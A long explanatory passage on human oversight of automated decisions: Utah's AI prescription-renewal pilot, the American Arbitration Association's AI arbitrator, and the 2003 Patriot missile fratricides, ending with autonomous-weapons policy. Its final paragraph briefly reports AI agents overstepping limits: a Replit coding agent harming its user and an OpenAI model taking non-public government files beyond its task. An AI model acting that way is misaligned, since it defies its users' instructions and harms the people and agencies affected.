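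Doctronic's system is supposed to ask about most of these things. The dispute is over whether its questions amount to an assessment, and whether ordinary refills meet the board's standard. If clinicians already approve many refills from a queue after a brief look, some patients would get a more thorough check from the software. But the office admits that there is limited precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal.

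The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That reasoning addresses the board's concern only during phase one. Once the system can send renewals before a physician sees them, the state will need evidence that the system itself is safe enough.

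Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the board only advises the department and could not stop the pilot. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. In May, Public Citizen supported suspending the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

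### Who pays when a renewal causes harm

Suppose the system renews a woman's apixaban without asking about the ibuprofen she has started taking, and she is hospitalised with internal bleeding. The agreement preserves her right to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Her cap would be $200, because two 90-day renewals at $4 each would have cost her only $8.

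The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to these terms in its May memorandum, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement for which doctors face malpractice claims. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer, deleting the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state's slides list updates to the terms to clarify liability but do not give the new wording.

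Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Such insurance helps a patient only if the company is liable, so the policy would be worth little to her if a court enforced the disclaimer. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because no one has yet brought the question before them.

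The agreement weakens two other forms of accountability. The state promises not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if they relied on the system and did not deal with the patient directly. It also exempts the software from a state telehealth rule that requires keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic must log every decision for review, but a patient who wants to prove that the system never asked about ibuprofen needs access to that log.

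### From renewals to new prescriptions

Mello raised further concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026). She thought the evidence before launch was limited and criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation or published results. The state has since published a summary and commissioned an outside evaluation, and its slides now list her among its advisers. She also pointed out that doctors use an expiring prescription as an occasion to see the patient and check for other problems. Even when a renewal is correct, the patient may miss that visit. Comparing the system's decisions with a physician's would not reveal this, because both decisions cover only whether to renew the drug.

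She considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. Utah soon approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion's system must escalate any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania, and must not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

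Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state announced three more health pilots on 5 October. August AI will handle refills much as Doctronic does, Expect Fitness will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health's system will prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne. In April, officials had reassured the medical board that Doctronic could not start new prescriptions. Less than six months later, they had agreed to let Nolla's system do so under phased supervision by clinicians.

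This wider use is not necessarily the unexamined kind that worries Mello, since each company has its own agreement and limits. The state has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Changes to Doctronic's existing service would be harder to assess. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including diabetes treatments, once the company has shown that the system is safe. But the current pilot excludes injectables, so even a perfect record would include no decisions about renewing them.

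## Deciding legal disputes with an AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private process in which the two sides of a dispute agree in writing to let a neutral third party decide it. Courts enforce the decision, called an award, and rarely overturn it.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body founded in 1926, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) limits it to cases that the parties argue entirely on paper. The AAA has since begun using it for commercial disputes as well. The software analyses the evidence and drafts the award, but a human arbitrator has to sign it, so the oversight is prior approval, as in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot. The AAA is the deployer, and each party is both a user and a person affected.

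### From claim to award

Suppose a contractor hits rock that nobody expected and spends $40,000 digging it out. The property owner refuses to pay, because the contract requires a written change order for extra work. All she has is an email from his site manager telling her to go ahead. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* set out what would happen next:

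1. The contractor files her claim and pays $2,500. The owner has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If he declines and their contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to the ordinary kind.
2. Both sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises each side's material, and that side confirms or corrects the summary.
3. The AI summarises the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline. Both sides can comment, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
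4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses them. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, as Mayer Brown (2025) reported from a webinar with one of its staff. It calls the parties the "first level of human oversight", and they can catch some mistakes. For example, the contractor can object if the summary leaves out the site manager's email. But the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so only the human arbitrator can notice if the analysis wrongly concludes that an email cannot count as a change order.

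Under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but the AAA says on its website that the tool does not make case decisions on its own. Both statements can be true if only a signed award counts as a decision, but the software's draft already names a winner when the arbitrator first reads it.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. The criteria matter because choosing arbitrators who finish quickly could also favour those who change the least. If a party objects to the arbitrator, for instance for bias, the AAA removes that person and the AI appoints another.

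### Cases, time and cost

The AAA advertises decisions that come 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025 before the service opened, it attributed nearly the same figures to "early testing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. On its current page, the AAA calls the savings "early results" but doesn't give the number of cases or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed.

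The AAA has also estimated that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would be a saving of 40–50%, about twice the advertised figure. But under the rules, if both sides use all their time and the owner makes no counterclaim, the contractor waits up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time allowed for comments. The 30–45 day estimate therefore depends on the parties filing early. An owner who expects to lose has little reason to do that, or to agree to a faster process at all.

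### What the signature guarantees

The signature means that a named person, who had to disclose any conflict of interest, had the power to rewrite the award and takes responsibility for it. *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, published by the American Arbitration Association in June 2026, argues that software cannot bring professional responsibility to a case the way a human can. But the signature does not show whether the arbitrator read the contractor's email or only the draft's description of it.

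The arbitrator's time is limited. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, and the $2,500 has to cover the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. If $1,500 of that went to the arbitrator, it would buy less than four hours for the entire case at $400 an hour. Repeating all the software's reading and reasoning would use up much of the saving, so the service is cheap partly because the arbitrator relies on the software for some of the work. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* says the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators examine the underlying material.

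Figures on how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts would help, but they would be hard to interpret alone. If arbitrators reversed the result in 2% of cases, the drafts might be very good, or the arbitrators might be accepting them too readily. The AAA could find out by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before they see the draft. If they agreed with the AI in 95% of cases when they read the draft first and 80% when they didn't, the draft would be changing the result in about 15 of every 100 cases. The comparison would show how independently arbitrators decide, though not which results were right.

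### What a losing party can challenge

If the arbitrator signs the draft and the contractor loses, she has ten business days to request a correction, but only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If she had won and the award mistakenly gave her $4,000 instead of $40,000, the arbitrator could fix it. But the arbitrator cannot reconsider whether the email was a change order.

A party to an arbitration can ask a court to set the award aside. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the court can do so only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government. Courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that a citation invented by AI would by itself be enough to set an award aside.

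She could allege that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, which would fit those grounds better, but she would struggle to prove it. She has never seen the draft, and by using the rules she agreed not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify. She can request copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential. She also consented to a preliminary decision by AI, so she could not object merely because the AI made one.

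*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how hard such a challenge can be even without that consent. In January 2025, before the AAA's system existed, a human arbitrator ruled against John LaPaglia in an AAA arbitration with Valve, which runs the Steam game store. In April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

LaPaglia's evidence was circumstantial. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the 29-page award arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. His petition also identified statements that neither side had put in evidence, such as one about competition in the Chinese games market. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), his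 lawyer's clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one paragraph, and its answer pointed to AI. That answer is weak evidence, since ChatGPT has no record of who wrote the paragraph. The statements from outside the record are more troubling, though an arbitrator could also have added them from memory or a web search.

The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on the AI allegations. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that a federal court must find a basis for jurisdiction in the petition itself and may not look to the underlying dispute for a question of federal law. The court can also hear a petition if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but LaPaglia's dispute fell short of that amount. The contractor's $40,000 claim would too, so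 she would probably have to go to a state court.

A challenge succeeded in Canada four months later, when the Quebec Superior Court in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court held that arbitrators may use AI to assist with a decision, but not to drive it. The invented citations were evidence that anyone could check, but a draft that cites real cases and weighs them badly provides no such evidence.

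The distinction between assisting and driving may be hard to apply to newer services. ADR Chambers (2026), a Toronto company, launched an AI platform for small disputes in August. Its software makes the factual and legal findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. The AI seems to be driving, but people who choose the service know that in advance.

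### Precedent and sympathy

Quinn Emanuel says the AI arbitrator makes outcomes somewhat more predictable because it applies reasoning from past awards to new disputes, but the firm asks whether this is worth the loss of human judgement. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) explored a version of that question by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken part in.

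The case was a simulated appeal by a man convicted of war crimes. Its four versions combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, with a precedent that supported or opposed the lower court's decision. In the original experiment, by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction about 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's, and the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o, by contrast, followed precedent strongly and showed no effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it into behaving more like the judges.

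The results for the judges are imprecise because only about 15 judges saw each defendant. A 95% confidence interval for the 45-point gap runs from roughly 15 to 75 points, and an effect of precedent as large as 30 points could have gone undetected. The precedent was also weak, so a judge could reasonably set it aside.

On this test, a lawyer who knew the precedents could have predicted GPT-4o's decisions more reliably than the judges'. The judges were also partly predictable, but from the defendant's character, which no lawyer could openly rely on. The judges' written reasons did not mention character, so reading them would not have revealed its influence. A human arbitrator's signed reasons could likewise omit what decided a case, including the influence of an AI draft.

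It is debatable whether the judges did worse. A *Washington Post* column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that their response to sympathy shows either fallibility or superior wisdom. In a war crimes appeal it looks more like fallibility, because a defendant's likeability does not make a conviction unsound.

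A departure from the rule is easier to defend in the contractor's case. Suppose the contract also requires her to give notice of extra work within seven days. She gave it on the ninth day because she was in hospital after an accident on the site. Meanwhile, the owner watched her crew dig and raised no objection. If the arbitrator applies the deadline strictly, she loses $40,000. Many legal systems would let an arbitrator find that the owner had waived the deadline by letting the work continue. An arbitrator moved by her situation may look harder for that exception, whereas one who simply applies the deadline is more predictable and harsher. Strictness usually benefits the party who drafted the contract.

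In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o ignored sympathy that had no legal relevance. It might still have given weight to hardship that was legally relevant, so the experiment does not show that a model would miss the exception. The AAA's system also differs from GPT-4o working alone, because the association trained it on past awards and a person reviews its drafts. That training may make it repeat earlier arbitrators' mistakes.

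Following precedent is also only one kind of predictability. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal language and found that changing the format of a question could reverse their conclusions. The models' answers correlated only weakly or moderately with people's. A model could follow the leading case every time and still give a different answer on whether an email is "written" when someone rephrases the question.

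A sentencing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), is more favourable. Every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The average is an acknowledged stand-in for the correct sentence, which nobody knows. This measure rewards conformity. If five judges give the same burglar 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, their sentences differ from the average of 24 by a mean of 7.2 months, while a model that answers 20 is off by only four. The measure counts the 12-month sentence as an error whether the judge was careless or noticed a reason for leniency that the others overlooked.

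In a later lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that language models already influence legal decisions but are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) now offers parties a Resolution Simulator, announced in March, which uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to produce a non-binding decision from one side's documents. The contractor could use it to forecast the outcome before paying to file, but the forecast would lack the owner's evidence, and the human arbitrator might disagree with it. If the contractor could afford to run it many times, she could rewrite her argument until the software accepted it, which would make her brief more persuasive to the AI without making her claim any stronger.

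### Consent and its limits

Both parties have to agree before the AAA's software can be used in their dispute. Membiela and Haueisen (2025), in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, treat this consent as the foundation of the arrangement. A contractor who distrusts the AI can choose ordinary arbitration instead. Australians whose benefits or care depend on an automated decision have no such choice, and an older person who distrusts the aged-care tool can only ask for a review afterwards.

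The parties' consent justifies some unpredictability in an AI arbitrator that would be harder to defend in a state's automated decisions. Two companies may reasonably prefer a quick, cheap decision with a slightly higher risk of error, and both bear that risk. When a government agency automates a claimant's case, she may bear the errors while the agency keeps the savings. The state therefore owes her stronger protection, such as a review that can change the substance of the decision as well as correct its arithmetic.

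But the parties to an arbitration consent without knowing the system's error rate or how often arbitrators change its drafts. The agreement also binds only the parties, although a subcontractor waiting for a share of the $40,000 may lose as much as the contractor.

Consent will mean less if the service spreads to contracts that one side writes. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects the tool to handle consumer and employment disputes eventually. Parties can agree to use it before a dispute arises, so a worker who finds an AI arbitration clause in a job offer may have to accept it or turn down the job.

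American law has not settled whether parties can agree to remove the human arbitrator altogether. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes that the 1925 act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on their own terms, which might include a decision by machine. But she doubts that an award no human signed would be valid. In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, even if the parties preferred it, and sent the bill to the state Assembly. Horton warns that a state's outright ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal act.

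## The Patriot missile system and human judgment over weapons

The crew of a Patriot air defence battery may have a minute to decide whether to launch a missile, whereas an arbitrator has days to check an AI's draft award before signing it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. Soldiers were overseeing the system both times. Patriot follows programmed rules and has no language model, but in one mode it can select and attack a target without a person's approval. The armed forces use the system, and the people it affects include anyone flying within range.

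### Why air defence relies on automation

A ballistic missile 60 kilometres away and travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second will arrive in 40 seconds. If 20 such missiles arrive together, a crew that approves each shot separately has an average of two seconds per missile. In that time, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains, Patriot's radar has to detect and identify the target, and its computer has to calculate where an interceptor can meet it. The interceptor receives corrections by radio in flight, then tracks the target with its own radar as it closes in.

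John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He accepts that automation is needed in a mass attack, because people could not keep up if they had to approve or closely supervise every shot.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Classifies objects and supports the crew's decisions | Classifies objects and carries out the attack |
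| If the crew does nothing | The system does not fire | The system fires |
| What the crew can do | Authorise or refuse the launch; abort the missile in flight | Halt the attack; abort the missile in flight |
| Form of oversight | Prior approval | Supervision |

In automatic mode, the crew can do little to influence how the software reaches its decision, except stop it. The engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is crowded and mistakes in identification are more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

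When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this policy in the 1991 Gulf War because semi-automatic mode gave too little support against Iraq's Scud missiles. The Army came to trust automatic mode despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of this reliance, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

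### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. As one began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. On the crew's screen, it appeared to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

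The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet. It killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, whose names appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed at once:

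| Safeguard | Why it did not protect the Tornado |
|---|---|
| Rules for classifying missiles | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Encrypted identification signal (Mode 4) | The aircraft's equipment did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning |
| Unencrypted identification signal (Mode 1) | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
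| Contact with battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Planned flight routes | The planners had not taken account of where the batteries were and how far they could fire |
| The crew's decision | The crew had about a minute, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms |

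The inquiry concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment, the aircraft could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

Accounts differ on who or what released the missile. The British summary states that the crew launched it, while Hawley links the accident to the Army's use of automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's operation in the war as "largely automatic". Even if a soldier did press the button, human approval before launch did not prevent the accident, because the crew lacked the information they needed to refuse.

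The software had already counted the missing reply as a sign that the object was hostile, so when the crew considered it too, they were repeating part of the software's classification instead of checking it. The missing reply was also poor evidence because, according to the Defense Science Board, Mode 4 performed very badly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. A view of the wider airspace would have been a more independent check, and the British inquiry thought it would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

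The inquiry also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the Patriot crew had waited. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed them in that time. They followed the rules of engagement, and they had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still choose a target, but no missile could be fired until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

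On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an attack and then decide whether to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

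The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. As it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004), died instantly.

The tactical director needed to know which mode the batteries were in to predict what his order would do. Hawley thinks the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The commanders had added a human decision, but the director carried it out through a control that both prepared the launcher and released the missile. Separate commands would have let him prepare the launcher without firing.

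He could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts that they knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

### Rare errors among thousands of flights

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

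Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,000 flights. Patriot engaged 11 targets, counting the nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of its targets were friendly. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the second figure, because it describes the cases in which the system identifies a target to engage. The first figure makes the system look very reliable because it also counts all the flights that Patriot never engaged.

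If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistaken shootdowns had stayed at two, only about 0.2% of the targets would have been friendly. The board made a similar point about Patriot's design, which assumed heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The amount of trust that the same software and crew deserve could therefore differ from one war to another.

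### What the armed forces changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission. The change effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the loss of protection did not harm the coalition. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

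The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, sharing more information between air defence systems, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, so that batteries would less often have to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification signal with a control authority after take-off. He also called for a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's equipment could fail.

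The US Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and Hawley reports that it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

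The work itself makes supervision difficult. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, requested a study because he worried about crews' lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley quotes Vane describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, and they need deep knowledge of the software to recognise its rare errors. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

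*Patriot Wars* also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Developers usually fix the requirements at the start and leave most evaluation until the design is nearly complete. If testers then find that crews misunderstand a display, there may be little time or money to change it. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues from four cases, including the Patriot accidents, that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents that people might otherwise blame on crews.

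### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

Hawley's 1992 paper anticipated the kinds of mistake that Patriot crews would make. He adds that psychologists are much worse at predicting when such mistakes will happen or how many there will be. Knowing what kinds of mistake to expect might help a safety officer redesign training, but it would not tell a pilot whether a particular flight is safe.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes predicting what a military AI system will do from understanding why it does it. An officer who has watched hundreds of tests may predict that Patriot will flag a certain kind of descent without knowing which measurements cause this. An engineer who wrote the classification rules could explain why the Tornado met them, but might never have expected a friendly aircraft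 to do so.

Crews need to be able to predict what the system will do so they can decide whether to switch on automatic mode in a particular airspace. They also need to understand the system well enough to judge whether to believe an alarm. A crew that knew how broad the missile criteria were would have had a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and co-authors examine the wider use of AI in defence in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security: The Predictability Problem* (2022). They ask whether people can foresee a system's outcomes, correct or mistaken, when they deploy it. Suppose an autonomous drone finds and destroys an enemy radar that its commander did not know about. The strike may be lawful and useful, but it could still endanger a friendly patrol the commander had sent to the same valley. A low error rate would not solve this problem, because the commander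 also needs to know roughly where and when the drone will act.

### The American rule on human judgment

Hawley complains that the Pentagon long required "positive human control" over automated air defence without clearly defining it. Officials could claim to meet the requirement by having someone sit at the control station.

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its general policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set one level for every weapon or require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon that then selects individual targets itself.

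Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. They must test again after significant changes. Trained operators must understand the controls, be able to see the system's state, and know how to switch its functions on and off. In the F/A-18 case, for example, the tactical director could not safely give his order without knowing the batteries' mode.

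Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces put them into service. The directive exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption allows for the need for speed, but it covers much the same kind of work Patriot did in 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

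The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, even those that target people. It leaves military and civilian officials to judge whether a particular design meets the requirements.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over whether a supplier could set limits on the use of its product beyond those in law. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them.

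Pentagon officials argued that the armed forces, not a private company, should decide how to use a product within the law. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Both sides had an argument about accountability. Officials answer to elected leaders for military decisions, and a company does not. But Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, and a weapon that misidentifies people harms them whether or not its use was lawful. The inconsistency the Princeton team measured in agents gives some support to Amodei's claim, although it is not an error rate for choosing targets.

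A supplier can refuse to let its models be used in a weapon, but the Pentagon can then turn to another company with looser terms. Only a law or a treaty could apply the same limit to every supplier.

### Speed, precision and the Red Cross case

A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. This creates a legal difficulty because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander has to make these judgments before the weapon determines the details of the attack.

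The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path once fired, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two groups of these weapons, which JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes as those whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force and those that deliberately target people. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC argues that clear rules would also help developers avoid costly redesigns.

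Patriot shows how hard it would be to draft the ban on unpredictable weapons. In 2003, its crews could predict that it would attack objects that met its criteria, but they did not foresee that a Tornado would meet them or that a missile would hit an F/A-18 while seeking a false target. A treaty that banned every weapon capable of such surprises might remove most missile defences, while one that banned only weapons with completely unforeseeable effects might ban almost nothing. Restrictions on where and when a weapon may operate would be easier to apply. For example, a battery that may use automatic mode only outside the corridors reserved for friendly aircraft is more predictable to pilots, even if its software stays the same.

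The military case for autonomy rests partly on speed, which matters most against massed missiles, and partly on precision. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that automated identification and guidance could help forces hit military targets more accurately and reduce harm to civilians. A missile that can recognise a tank as it approaches may avoid a bus that has driven between them since launch. But precision helps only if the weapon has the right target, and the PAC-3 that hit the F/A-18 was guided accurately to the wrong object.

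Patriot defends against missiles and aircraft, whose speed and flight path help identify them. Deciding whether a person on the ground is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender requires much more context, and there is often time to decide more slowly. The need for fast decisions is therefore a much weaker argument for weapons that hunt individual people than for missile defence.

It is unclear how far armed forces have already delegated attacks to autonomous weapons. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists who said that drones capable of striking independently had already appeared in some conflicts. Both accounts may be right, because a person may still have been directing those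 drones. Public information often does not show how much control a person had over a particular attack.

### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into a binding protocol.

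Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block agreement. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document.

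On 21 November, the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group will develop it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

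The compromise commits governments to more than another round of general discussion, but it adds no new limits on weapons in the meantime. Existing humanitarian law still applies. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. These states could pursue a treaty outside the convention, where neither Russia nor the United States could block it alone, but it would bind only countries that joined.

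## Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2025 and 2026

Patriot's software fired on friendly aircraft while in a mode its crews had chosen. In two later incidents, language-model agents did things their users had forbidden or never authorised. A coding agent from the software company Replit harmed its own user, and an experimental OpenAI model took non-public files from an Australian government agency unrelated to the model's task.

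### The Replit deletion

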